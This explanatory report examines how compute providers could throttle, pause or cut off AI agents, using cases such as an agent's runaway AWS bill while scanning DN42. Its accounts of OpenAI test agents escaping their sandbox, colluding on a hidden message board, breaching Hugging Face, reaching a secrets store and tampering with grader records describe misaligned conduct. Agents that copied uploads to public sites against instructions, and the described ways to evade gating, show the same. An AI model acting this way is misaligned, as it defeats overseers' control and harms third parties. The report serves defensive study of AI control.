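# Slowing or cutting off an AI agent's compute when its behaviour looks dangerous

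## What the proposal is and where it would act

Resource gating is a proposal to control AI agents by restricting their computing power. An agent here is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, running code or buying services. Every step takes computing power, which the operator (the person or company that deploys the agent) usually rents from a compute provider such as a cloud company. The provider could therefore run the agent at full speed while its behaviour looks normal, and slow it, pause it or cut it off when its behaviour looks dangerous. Parts of such a scheme already exist, though cloud companies built them mainly to stop thieves who use stolen access keys.

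### The DN42 incident

DN42 is a hobby network whose volunteers practise the routing techniques of the real internet. On 9 May 2026 an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request there. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent and asked the administrators to register it so that it could "create an index of the network". Lan Tian (2026) published the exchange and the volunteers' chat about it in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent said its operator had given it a credential for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which would expire the following week. A credential is a password, key or similar secret that proves to a provider whose account a request belongs to, so any person or program that holds it can spend that account's money.

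The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and get its operator's permission. It came back the same day with permission and a plan. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post based on Lan Tian's account, the agent planned to scan a block of about 2^120 addresses every hour at 100 gigabits per second. One volunteer estimated that scanning just 2^64 addresses, a minute fraction of the block, would take on the order of a thousand years at that speed. The scan would also have hit people whose connections carry between 0.1 and 1 gigabit per second, and could have knocked them offline every hour.

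The agent rented five large virtual machines for this. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that software presents as a separate computer, and a customer can start one with a single request. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that each had 48 processor cores and that the agent also added load balancers and other services. People who discussed the case online thought a $5-a-month server would have been enough. About a day after the first post, the operator shut the agent down, complaining of charges on the card. The bill came to $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

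The operator blamed the bill on a template, a file that describes a set of machines and services so that AWS can build the whole set at once. By the operator's account, the agent applied the same template repeatedly, and each pass added another copy of everything. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that this explanation rests on the operator's word. Public records can't confirm it, and they don't show whether the operator had set up any spending alert. One DN42 participant complained about "30 aws servers", which would fit six copies of a five-machine set, but the remark was a jibe and may not have been a real count.

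If the operator's explanation is right, the launch of the second or third copy was a fairly good, early point for AWS to step in. The first launch would have been a poor one, since plenty of legitimate customers start five big machines. An engineer may well rebuild the same set several times in a day, but would normally take down the old copy first. AWS's activity log records a launch within minutes, according to InfoQ, while the cost of that launch reaches the billing data about a day later. AWS updates its budget tool at most three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. So a rule tied to launches could have acted at the third copy, while a rule tied to spending would probably have acted many hours later. Some of this lag is a design choice. Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025) describes an option to refresh budgets every hour on the company's data platform, for customers willing to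 pay for the extra computing.

The volunteers understood what the agent was up to. By 10:24 on the first morning, one of them had picked out the words about an index as worrying. They could not switch anything off, so they set about wasting the agent's money. AWS could have shut everything down at once, but it had no particular reason to know that DN42 existed.

### The four parts of a gate

Resource gating uses a rule to reduce, pause or end an AI agent's access to computing power. Anyone designing such a scheme has to make four decisions.

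The gate could apply to a session (a single run of an agent), the agent across all its runs, the account it runs on, or a customer who may hold many accounts. A wider scope can stop unrelated work. Kelly describes this problem with spending limits that a company ties to an account or a shared key. Even when such a limit trips correctly, it halts every other job that uses the same key.

The signal is a measurement taken while the agent runs and used as evidence about what it is doing. Signals come from telemetry, the records that machines automatically produce about their own operation, such as launches, network traffic and processor load. The rule turns the signal into a decision. In the simplest case, the rule is a threshold, a value above which the provider acts. The response is what the provider then does. The provider may throttle the agent, which slows it without stopping it, suspend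 it but keep its data so that it can resume, or end its access permanently.

AWS already runs a control that closely resembles this proposal. When it learns that a customer's key has leaked, it applies a quarantine policy to the key's owner. AWS says the policy denies certain actions and leaves existing resources alone. Sysdig's *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* describes the common case, in which AWS scans public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and automatically quarantines any key it finds. The table compares this policy with a hypothetical rule that would have suited the DN42 agent.

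| Part | AWS key quarantine | Invented rule for DN42 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it applies to | The user whose key leaked | The credential the agent holds |
| Signal | The key appears in public | Launches of identical sets of machines |
| Rule | Any match | A third copy while two are still running |
| Response | Deny listed actions, including new machines | Refuse new launches and alert the operator |

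The quarantine is not strictly resource gating, because a leaked key shows that the credential is compromised, not what anyone is doing with it. But it does show that a response that blocks named actions needs its list kept up to date. Datadog's *Known compromised IAM user access key* warns that version 2 of the policy blocks new machines but still lets an intruder do a wide range of other damage if the stolen key allows it. In October 2024 AWS added about 29 actions to the blocked list, and Sysdig infers that AWS had been watching what intruders do with stolen keys.

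The invented rule also has a gap, which can be roughly estimated. If the jibe about 30 servers was accurate and six equal copies ran all day, refusing the third copy would have left two running and cut the cost from about $6,500 to about $2,200. To save the remaining $2,200, AWS would have had to pause machines that were already working, without knowing whether the operator wanted them.

### Quotas, permissions, kill switches and power cuts

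A fixed quota gives every customer the same ceiling and cannot take into account what a particular run has done so far. A quota of ten machines would have stopped the DN42 agent at its third copy, but it would also have stopped every honest customer who needed more than ten. Quotas do act quickly, because, as Kelly explains, AWS checks them against the request itself and can refuse a launch without waiting for a bill.

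Permissions set which actions an account or credential may carry out. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends barring agents from the expensive types of machine. That would very likely have prevented the DN42 affair, at no cost and with tools that AWS has offered for years. But somebody has to choose permissions before the agent starts, and this operator had given the agent full access. Permissions are also checked separately for each action, and launching a set of machines may be fine once but alarming the sixth time. Resource gating would add a way to judge each action in light of the earlier ones.

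A kill switch in the operator's hands works if the operator is paying attention and wants the agent to stop. The DN42 operator took a day to act, and some operators would never use the switch. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes an attack that Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed in July 2026. The operator was the attacker, who sent the agent one instruction over the messaging service Telegram and left it to work alone. The agent then surveyed widely used software products, searched for new attack code and chose its own next target. When the operator is the attacker, someone else has to stop the agent, and the compute provider is one of the few parties that can.

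Resource gating targets one agent or account and leaves the others in the data centre running. Cutting power to the whole building, which is how people sometimes picture the proposal, would stop every customer inside, require no evidence about any of them, and fail to stop an agent that also has machines in another building.

### Three layers where a provider could act

The lowest layer is the rented machine, which AWS supplied in the DN42 case. The provider can shut down virtual machines, cut their network connections or refuse to start new ones. It is the only party that directly controls the physical resources, but it also has the least access to any statement of what the agent is for.

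Sandbox and agent platforms sit above it. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a program can run code without touching anything outside. DeepInfra currently runs an agent platform. Its customers pick an agent framework, the software that runs the agent's steps, and the company sets it up on a managed virtual machine with its own key for model access. The machine's state survives stops and restarts, so DeepInfra could stop an agent and later resume it, which is suspension in the sense used here. It could also disable that agent's key without affecting the customer's other agents, which makes the key a much more precise target than a shared cloud account. But DeepInfra controls only its own platform, so if the agent also holds an AWS credential, any machines it has rented from AWS keep running.

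The top layer is access to the model. Most agents send text to a provider that runs the model and get text back. Each exchange is an API call, a request from one program to another in an agreed format. Providers measure the text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and generally charge by the token. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out models from several companies, is part of this layer. InfoQ reports that intruders took a three-person agency's AWS keys from a virtual machine and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. The agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, was charged $14,000 for a single day. According to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, AWS's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, now checks for attacks that run up a customer's model bill.

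Cutting off the model stops an agent from working out its next step, but doesn't stop what it has already started. If a model provider had blocked the DN42 agent, the agent would have stopped responding, but its machines would have kept costing money. The agent could have kept arguing with the volunteers if AWS had shut down the machines but another company supplied the model. Kelly similarly argues that tools that meter model calls would have missed the DN42 bill entirely, because renting a server is not a model call. Some operators run a freely downloadable model on a rented machine, so they have no model provider and the top layer is missing.

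### The two hopes

Resource gating is attractive because, unlike better instructions or better training, it should work without the agent's cooperation. An instruction to stop works only if the model follows it, but a machine that a provider refuses to start does not start, regardless of how the model interprets the refusal.

This holds only while the control stays out of the agent's reach. AWS's description of its quarantine policy asks customers not to remove it, which implies that they can. An agent with full access to its operator's account, like the one in the DN42 case, may well be able to remove it too, and the control would then depend on the agent's cooperation after all. The provider would have to keep the control on its own side, where no credential that a customer can hand over would allow its removal.

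The other hope is that gating gives people time to investigate. The value of that time varies widely. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report about an agent that a financial company had set to reconciling its accounts. The agent hit a corrupted record, tried to force a correction in a loop, and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. That is at least $14 a second, so ten minutes spent working out what was going on would have cost the company over $8,000. At the DN42 agent's average pace, ten minutes cost about $45. Pausing the agent during the investigation brings either figure close to zero. Billing data that arrives once or twice a day would have come too late for the accounting agent, which did all its damage within the hour.

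A pause does little harm only if it affects the right customer. A false positive is a harmless agent or customer that the rule treats as dangerous, and a faulty signal can produce many at once. In July 2026, a pricing error in AWS's cost display gave customers absurd estimates. Dina (2026) reports in *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* that one customer who had used 19 cents' worth of services received an estimate of $2.5 billion. Amazon said that the figures did not reflect actual usage, according to Shanklin (2026) in *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*. If AWS had tied an automatic spending rule to those estimates, it would have cut that customer off.

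## What a provider can observe, and what it shows

A faulty measurement, like the $2.5 billion estimate, is only one way a signal can mislead. A provider that plans to slow or cut off an agent's compute can check a signal against three criteria before relying on it. The signal should appear far more often when an agent is doing damage than when it isn't. It should arrive early enough for someone to act before the harm occurs. And it should be hard to fake, meaning that an agent can make it look normal only by giving up speed, money or part of its goal.

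The DN42 agent's repeated launches are a timely signal because they appeared in AWS's log within minutes. They also distinguish the agent fairly well from ordinary customers, few of whom need several copies of the same large setup. But they are easy to disguise. An agent could evade a rule about identical copies by varying each set of machines a little, and it would lose nothing by doing so.

### Consumption

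Consumption covers the load on processors and accelerators (chips suited to AI, mostly graphics processors, or GPUs), how fast the account spends money, and how many tokens the agent uses. Providers at every layer can observe some of this because they all bill for some kind of usage. A cloud company meters machine-hours, a sandbox platform meters running time, and a model provider counts tokens.

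Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six compute providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out how much providers' records show. They concluded that providers can use data they mostly hold already to identify the type of work, such as training a large model or running a finished one, and to estimate how much computing it has used. Some of these records are more reliable than others. A customer can invent a name or billing address, and can disguise its machines' power use and the traffic between them, though this would probably slow the work. It can hardly alter the record of which machines it rented and for how long, because the provider keeps that record itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still ranks billing and usage records as the most immediately available layer of monitoring.

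Providers can't tell from billing records what a customer's work is about. Without the customer's code and data, they don't know what went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues also judged that, at the time, a provider could not withdraw service from a model that was behaving dangerously, for instance by spreading like a computer worm, without looking directly at code or data. Resource gating is nearly the same idea, so their conclusion is a serious problem for any version of it that relies on billing records alone.

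Their confidence about type and amount also depends on the size of the workload. They had in mind training runs on tens of thousands of accelerators, which few customers can afford and no provider could overlook. Agents use far less computing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a report on detecting AI systems that have slipped out of human control, estimates that a highly active agent might produce 5 million tokens a day at a cost of about $75. Many small businesses spend more than that on computing.

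Workload classification, which sorts jobs by type from their physical traces, has improved a good deal since 2024. Heim and colleagues described classifiers with about 95% accuracy and warned that a 5% error rate might still be too high for real use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings from each GPU once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs of 162 jobs and built a classifier to distinguish ML training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work, so a flag was about 32 times as likely for a training job as for other work. The classifier worked almost as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty.

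Rahman and Tajdari then tried to beat their own classifier over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. In the last round the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. Training is hard to disguise because it has to correct the model as well as run it, which takes about three times the energy of running it alone. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a single GPU's power cable, which requires no access to the software, and distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, so the same job would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

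These results are excellent, but they seldom matter for agents, because most agents don't train models. Malicious and helpful agents alike call a model, wait, run some code and call the model again. The classifiers would help if an agent tried to train a model without permission. They could also help with a few recognisable loads such as cryptocurrency mining, which earlier researchers cited by Rahman and Tajdari tried to spot from processor counters. Measurements taken from further away would not help even in these cases. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the consumption behind one meter as a dominant training run over a background of smaller jobs, and any single agent would be indistinguishable from that background.

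A sudden rise in spending or token counts is ambiguous because it could come from a stolen key, an agent stuck in a loop or a product that has just become popular. An agent can also stay under a threshold on either measure by working more slowly, though this at least delays its work.

### Network traffic

A company that rents out machines knows where their traffic goes and how much they send, and some companies bill for the volume. These companies generally can't read the contents, because most internet traffic is encrypted. A sandbox platform can see the same things for each agent separately. A model provider sees only the traffic sent to it, unless it also runs the agent's tools.

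Agents often contact new hosts during ordinary work, so a new destination is not enough to show that an agent is dangerous. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent asked to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. The agent queried a database of scholarly articles, then two general search engines, and got little from any of them. The task was harmless and the agent solved it, but a provider watching only the traffic would have seen a program trying one host after another.

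Bühler and colleagues also describe two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent that already had the right data uploaded it to a public text-sharing site, without permission, to get a link it could cite. In the other, agents building a spreadsheet together had instructions to use only local files, but when a fault cut them off from one another's work, they exchanged it over a public file-sharing site. A rule about new destinations could have caught both cases, which a rule about outgoing volume would probably have missed, but it could also have flagged harmless agents that share files. An agent can also easily make its traffic look normal by sending data through a service that millions of people use.

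Most agents have to contact their model, so *Signals in the Noise* calls watching traffic to the big model providers the most reliable detection method now available. It also says that ordinary developers produce so much of this traffic that its volume means little, and only unusual scale or timing stands out. Both claims can be true if the aim is to find agents, because the traffic shows that an agent is probably there but almost nothing about what it is doing. An agent that runs a downloaded model on its own machine doesn't produce this traffic at all.

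*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for unapproved agents on company computers. The detector gets better results by combining several signals that are each ambiguous alone. It links them using the identity of the program and of the remote service the program contacts. This method also shows only whether an agent is present. A cloud company would have the harder job of telling good agents from bad ones, usually without seeing which program is running.

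### Identity, credentials and new machines

Identity signals include new accounts, logins from unfamiliar places and requests for unusual permissions. A cloud company sees these in its own access records without looking at the customer's data. A sandbox platform sees them for its own accounts, while a model provider may see little more than which key an agent is using.

Harmless customers set off the same signals. A company installing a new service creates accounts and often asks for broad permissions, and so does an engineer on the first day of a project. An agent that already holds a powerful credential can do a lot of harm without asking for anything, as the DN42 agent did with its operator's full access. But if an agent needs more access and requests it through the provider's systems, it can't keep the request out of the provider's records. It can avoid the signal only by going without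 the access those systems would grant. The signal also often comes early, because an agent has to gain access before it can misuse it.

A cloud company will almost certainly know when an agent creates more machines, because the company has to carry out each launch. But launches are also routine. Many websites add machines automatically when visitors arrive, and testing systems start and discard them all day. An agent can also space out its launches to make them less noticeable. Additional agents are harder to count than machines. OpenAI trains its leading models to hand parts of a task to helper agents, and a model provider may see these only as more calls on the same API key.

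### Actions and reasoning

An agent's actions and written reasoning distinguish harmful from harmless use better than any other evidence, but they are also the evidence that the fewest providers can see. A model provider receives the agent's instructions and tool results, and generates its reasoning. A sandbox platform can record commands and files. A company that rents out machines normally sees neither the agent's actions nor its reasoning.

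Bühler and colleagues explain why an agent's own logs are incomplete. If an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, the log shows the command that ran the script but not the reading or the upload. The log also depends on what the agent reports about itself. Their system instead records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open a file, start another program or use the network. Fixed rules applied to these records flagged four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. That is encouraging, but 50 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. *AgentSight* (2025), which also monitors agents from outside, slowed them by less than 3% and detected wasteful loops, the kind of fault that led to the accounting agent's $50,000 bill.

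Such rules act at the moment of the forbidden act, so they are fast, but someone has to decide what is forbidden. A rule against contacting hosts outside an approved list needs a list for each task, and only the operator is likely to have one. A provider also can't simply flag agents that stray from their task. Among tasks on which all three runs had passed the tests, Bühler and colleagues found that the agent had done things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and had read the grading files in 7%. On rented machines, the customer controls the operating system and would have to agree to a monitor inside it, but a sandbox platform could build one in.

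Reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Some model providers return it only in encrypted form, so the operator and the sandbox platform can't read it and the model provider has to check it. *Signals in the Noise* adds that some providers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs. In principle, a model can also easily fake its reasoning by writing a harmless reason for a harmful act.

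Confidential computing could hide much of this from the company that owns the machines. It runs code in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor where the machine's owner can't read the code. Heim and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 accelerator and server processors from AMD and Intel already offer one. A provider that hosts an agent this way can't read the agent's commands, files or prompts. The provider still knows what the customer rented and for how long, and can still measure power draw and see how much traffic leaves and where it goes.

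This changes less than one might expect for a company that rents out machines. Such companies already promise not to look at customers' data except to keep the machines working or when the law compels them, and privacy law limits them further. Confidential computing would prevent them from looking even when those exceptions apply. A sandbox platform would lose much more, because its main advantage is that it can record what agents do.

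The same technology could let a customer prove selected facts about its workload. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes checks that confirm a property of a workload without direct access to the customer's code or data. An operator might one day use such checks to prove which model its agent runs and which tools the agent can reach. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that such methods were still unproven in everyday use.

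### The three tests applied

The table gives a rating for each kind of signal as a provider would see it today. The ratings are judgements, and could easily be higher or lower in a particular case.

| Signal | Best view | Separates harmful from harmless? | Arrives before the harm? | Costly to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Every layer, each for what it bills | Poorly | Meters yes, bills often no | Somewhat: hiding takes time |
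| Network traffic | Machines, sandbox | Poorly on its own | Sometimes; one small upload can be enough to do harm | No |
| Identity and credentials | Machines | Fairly well, if the agent seeks more access | Often | Yes, unless it already holds a strong credential |
| New machines or agents | Machines; model provider in part | Fairly well for odd patterns | Usually, within minutes | Not very |
| Actions | Sandbox, model provider | Well, if someone has defined what is forbidden | At the moment of the act | Fairly, if recorded from outside |
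| Reasoning | Model provider | Well, if the reasoning is honest | Often before the act | No |

No signal in the table does well on every measure, which is the reason to combine them. Suppose that unusual permission requests and unusual launches are each ten times as common among harmful agents as among harmless ones. If the two signals are independent within each group, the combination is a hundred times as common among harmful agents. In practice they won't be independent, because a company starting a big new project will trigger both at once, so the real figure could be much closer to ten.

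### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking skills, agents escaped their isolated environment, coordinated with one another without permission and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a detailed technical report in August, which makes the incident an unusually good case for testing what a provider can learn from the signals it observes. Because OpenAI had built the models, ran the agents and controlled their environment, it could see more than almost any outside provider could, and customer privacy did not limit what it could inspect.

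The incident is also weak evidence of how often ordinary customers' agents would do the same, because it happened during internal evaluations that deliberately left out many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later found that its production setup could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The incident is much better evidence of how the warning signs looked to the people who received them.

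The earliest sign came in late May, about 46 days before the breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. This signal from the agents' actions was correct and left plenty of time to respond. But the company did not pass the information on properly, so the leaders who handled the security incident in early July did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered.

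On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about network probing. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The decision was bad in hindsight but fairly understandable. An agent taking a hacking test is supposed to act like a hacker, so network probing did little to distinguish a dangerous run from a normal one. The alert came two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, but a day after the agents had gained administrator access to an internal service.

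The agents' resource use became a warning sign late on 4 July, when their heavy activity knocked that service offline. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders discovered the administrator access, which was by then nine days old. They took the service down, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI had repaired the route of compromise it knew about, but it let the same models return to the same kind of task.

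Unusual identity-related requests triggered the alert that exposed what had happened, on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. By then the breach was eight days old, and Hugging Face had announced it three days earlier without knowing who was behind it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives as its first finding that OpenAI remained unaware for a week. The identity signal was strong enough to start a proper investigation, which is consistent with the table, but it came far too late for Hugging Face.

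It might have come in time for OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert, the agents were getting into a store of 956 secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. Once an agent holds those credentials, a provider can't fully trust the sensors' data. This is a good reason to run monitoring outside any system that an agent could take over, as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe does for power draw.

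A rule for detecting new agents would probably not have triggered an alert. Forlini reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, 700 of which later joined the attack. OpenAI had started these agents itself as separate test runs. The number of agents was normal, and they were dangerous because they worked together.

### Reasoning effort and the 30-minute rule

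OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the findings, links the incident to very high reasoning effort, which is roughly how much text a model may write to itself while it works. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to find the message board and join in. Task difficulty also mattered, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. By that count, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

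Reasoning effort would be easy to measure, because model providers already count tokens. But an agent that spends hours on a hard, legitimate problem uses just as many, and the evidence for the link comes from one evaluation and mainly one model. A provider could reasonably use long effort without progress to decide which agents to watch more closely, but it would be a poor reason to stop one.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if they had been running on these evaluations. The claim rests on tests against old records, after OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so it probably somewhat overstates how well the monitors would have done. Reasoning is still worth taking seriously as a signal. Some agents tried to fool the automatic graders by tampering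 with their own records and wrote about it quite openly in their reasoning, though another model might not.

OpenAI afterwards adopted a rule for responding to such signals. The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If those people can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

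This reverses the burden of proof. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, with a page at 12:03, staff would have had to pause the agents by 12:33, over two hours before the agents reached the secrets. Instead, responders were still removing the agents' accounts in the early hours of 20 July. The alert of 27 June was accurate, but responders had found an explanation for it, so the rule would have helped only if they had understood that explaining an alert doesn't make it false. Some harm also happens too fast for the rule to prevent. The notice could take up to half an hour and the check another half an hour, so a pause could have come after the accounting agent had already run up its $50,000 bill.

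Modal, an outside cloud compute provider, also had a chance to step in. From 9 July, almost two days before the breach of Hugging Face began, the agents ran code in a sandbox that belonged to a Modal customer. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the customer had left an access point open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was never compromised. The signals at Modal would have been hard to interpret. The sandbox was open to strangers' code and hosted another hacking test, so hostile-looking programs were normal there.

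A gate at Modal would also have penalised the wrong party. The harmful activity took place in the account of a customer who had no part in OpenAI's tests and whose only fault was a careless setting. Suspending the account could have stopped everything else the customer ran on Modal. Pausing the one sandbox would have done less damage, but it would still have taken the customer's own test offline.

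## Slowing, pausing and cutting off

Modal could have suspended its customer's whole account or paused only the sandbox the agents were using. A compute provider also has milder and harsher options, which differ in what they prevent and in how much the provider can fix if it acts against the wrong agent.

### Six responses in order of severity

| Response | What it prevents | What the provider can undo |
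|---|---|---|
| Log the behaviour and alert someone | Nothing, unless a person then acts | No need to undo anything |
| Hold an action and ask the agent to reconsider | Errors that the agent recognises on a second look | Everything except a short delay |
| Throttle the agent | Part of any harm that builds up over time | The limit, but not the lost time |
| Freeze the agent and keep its state | The agent's next actions | Nearly everything, if the pause is short |
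| Suspend the account | The next actions of everything on the account | The loss of access, but not the interruption to other work |
| Terminate the agent | The agent's next actions and any later return | Very little |

The two mildest responses, alerting staff and asking the agent to reconsider, depend on somebody's cooperation. OpenAI's alert of 27 June was accurate, but the staff who received it let the run continue. Asking an agent to reconsider can help if it has made a mistake or has followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. It is useless if the operator is an attacker and the agent is doing what they want.

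Freezing means suspending a single agent. The operating system stops the agent's programs where they are, keeps their memory, and can later resume them from the same point. A long freeze can do damage that the provider can't undo, because other programs time out waiting for the agent and its logins expire.

An agent loses more when it is terminated than most programs do. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of coding agents on software tasks. Each agent's plan and everything it had learned existed only in the running program, so killing the program would have erased them. Setting up a fresh environment and agent took between 31% and 48% of a task's total time. A second attempt may also differ greatly from the first. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. A platform that saves an agent's state between restarts,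 as DeepInfra's does, could avoid some of this loss.

Killing the program can also achieve too little. In *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, AWS warns customers against stopping an agent without revoking its credentials, because someone could restart it with the same identity and permissions. AWS recommends first saving a copy of the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations, then denying its role all permissions, and finally notifying dependent systems so they can switch to a fallback. It also recommends requiring more than one person to approve the agent's return. Saving the copy first protects the evidence, but the agent can keep using its credentials during the copying unless the operator freezes it beforehand.

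Some responses restrict what an agent can do without slowing it down. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, recommends several such responses for an agent under suspicion. The operator can disable tools that change anything outside, let the agent continue in a simulation, require human approval for each step, or cut its outgoing network traffic while keeping the session for investigators. A company that rents out machines could cut the traffic, but it couldn't switch an agent to simulation because it doesn't control the agent's tools.

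### The token bucket

Many throttles in cloud services work as a token bucket. Each token is a permit for one action, not a piece of text of the kind model providers count. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and gains *r* per second until it is full. A customer with no tokens left must wait or try again later. In any period of *t* seconds, the customer can therefore take at most *B* + *r* × *t* actions. AWS describes the capacity as the customer's burst limit and the refill as the rate the customer can sustain.

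In AWS's example of a limit on starting virtual machines, a customer can start 1,000 at once and two more every second after that, or 8,200 in the first hour. The DN42 agent, with perhaps 30 machines, would never have come near this limit.

A much smaller bucket would have slowed the agent. If AWS had allowed it ten permits at first and one more each hour, the agent could have started two of its five-machine sets immediately and another every five hours, with the sixth starting in hour 20. Over 24 hours, the six sets would have run for a total of 94 hours instead of 144, and the bill would have fallen from about $6,500 to about $4,300. Refusing the third set outright would have cut the bill to about $2,200.

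The throttle does worse because it only slows the launches, and machines that are already running keep costing money. By the end of the day, the agent would also have had all 30 machines. A token bucket limits the rate of actions but not the total number, so an agent that can wait can eventually take as many actions as it would have without the limit.

An ordinary bucket also has the same capacity and refill rate no matter how the customer behaves. Under resource gating, the provider would lower the refill rate as the agent's behaviour looked worse. A research system did something very similar in 2000.

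### pH and its doubling delays

pH, short for process homeostasis, was a modified version of the Linux operating system that slowed programs when they behaved oddly. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, argued that every detector of unusual behaviour raises false alarms, which makes it too risky to let one kill programs automatically. They wanted a response so mild that an occasional mistake would hardly matter.

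Like Bühler and colleagues' monitor, pH watches system calls. For each program, it records which calls normally precede which others within a window of six calls. A call counts as an anomaly if it forms a pair with an earlier call that is missing from this record. pH then counts the anomalies among the program's last 128 calls and delays each new call by

delay = factor × 2^(number of anomalies)

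Somayaji and Forrest set the factor to 4 and measured time in hundredths of a second. One recent anomaly delays a call by 4 × 2 = 8 hundredths, or 0.08 seconds. Four anomalies delay it by 0.64 seconds, twelve by about 164 seconds, and eighteen by nearly three hours.

The delay applies to every call the program makes, including normal ones, until the anomalies drop out of the last 128 calls. A cluster of four anomalies therefore delays a program by at least 80 seconds in total. People hardly notice the shortest delays, but long ones make other programs stop waiting for the delayed program, which effectively ends it. pH has no single point at which it switches from slowing a program to stopping it.

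Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks that each give an intruder root access (full control of the machine). One attack used sendmail, a mail program, to exploit a flaw in Linux. It was very conspicuous, with a single sendmail process producing 47 anomalies. pH responded with delays of at least two hours, which effectively stopped the attack. For intruders willing to wait, they suggested automatically killing any program that had been delayed for 30 minutes or more.

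The other two attacks targeted SSH, a program for logging in to a machine remotely, and each produced only four or five anomalies. With delays alone, an intruder who used a secret password built into the program could still log in, though the connection was much slower. An intruder who exploited a memory error in SSH got a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine, but every system call from it took an extra 0.64 seconds.

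pH could also refuse to let a suspicious program start another one. This stopped both SSH attacks, with or without delays, but did nothing against the sendmail attack, which created its root shell by a different route. Delay was effective against the attack that set off dozens of anomalies, and a ban on one particular action was effective against the two that set off only a few.

Somayaji and Forrest also ran pH on their own computers, where the false alarms were worse than they had hoped. Small programs such as a desktop clock made so many similar calls that pH soon treated its record of them as complete. When someone moved a window, the clock did something new and pH slowed it down. The same thing happened to the program that controls the display, where a delay could freeze the user's entire session. Starting and closing the display program a few times beforehand mostly prevented this by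 letting pH learn those patterns.

They also warned that an attacker could use pH to cripple a healthy program by provoking it into unusual but harmless behaviour. Agents are probably much easier to provoke than a mail program, because anyone who controls a page an agent reads can try to change what the agent does next.

### The virus throttle

pH had to learn what was normal for each program. A simpler approach is to limit something that attackers need and ordinary users seldom do. In 2002, Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses*, observed that an infected computer tries to contact as many different machines as possible, as fast as it can. A healthy computer contacts new machines more slowly and often returns to ones it has used recently.

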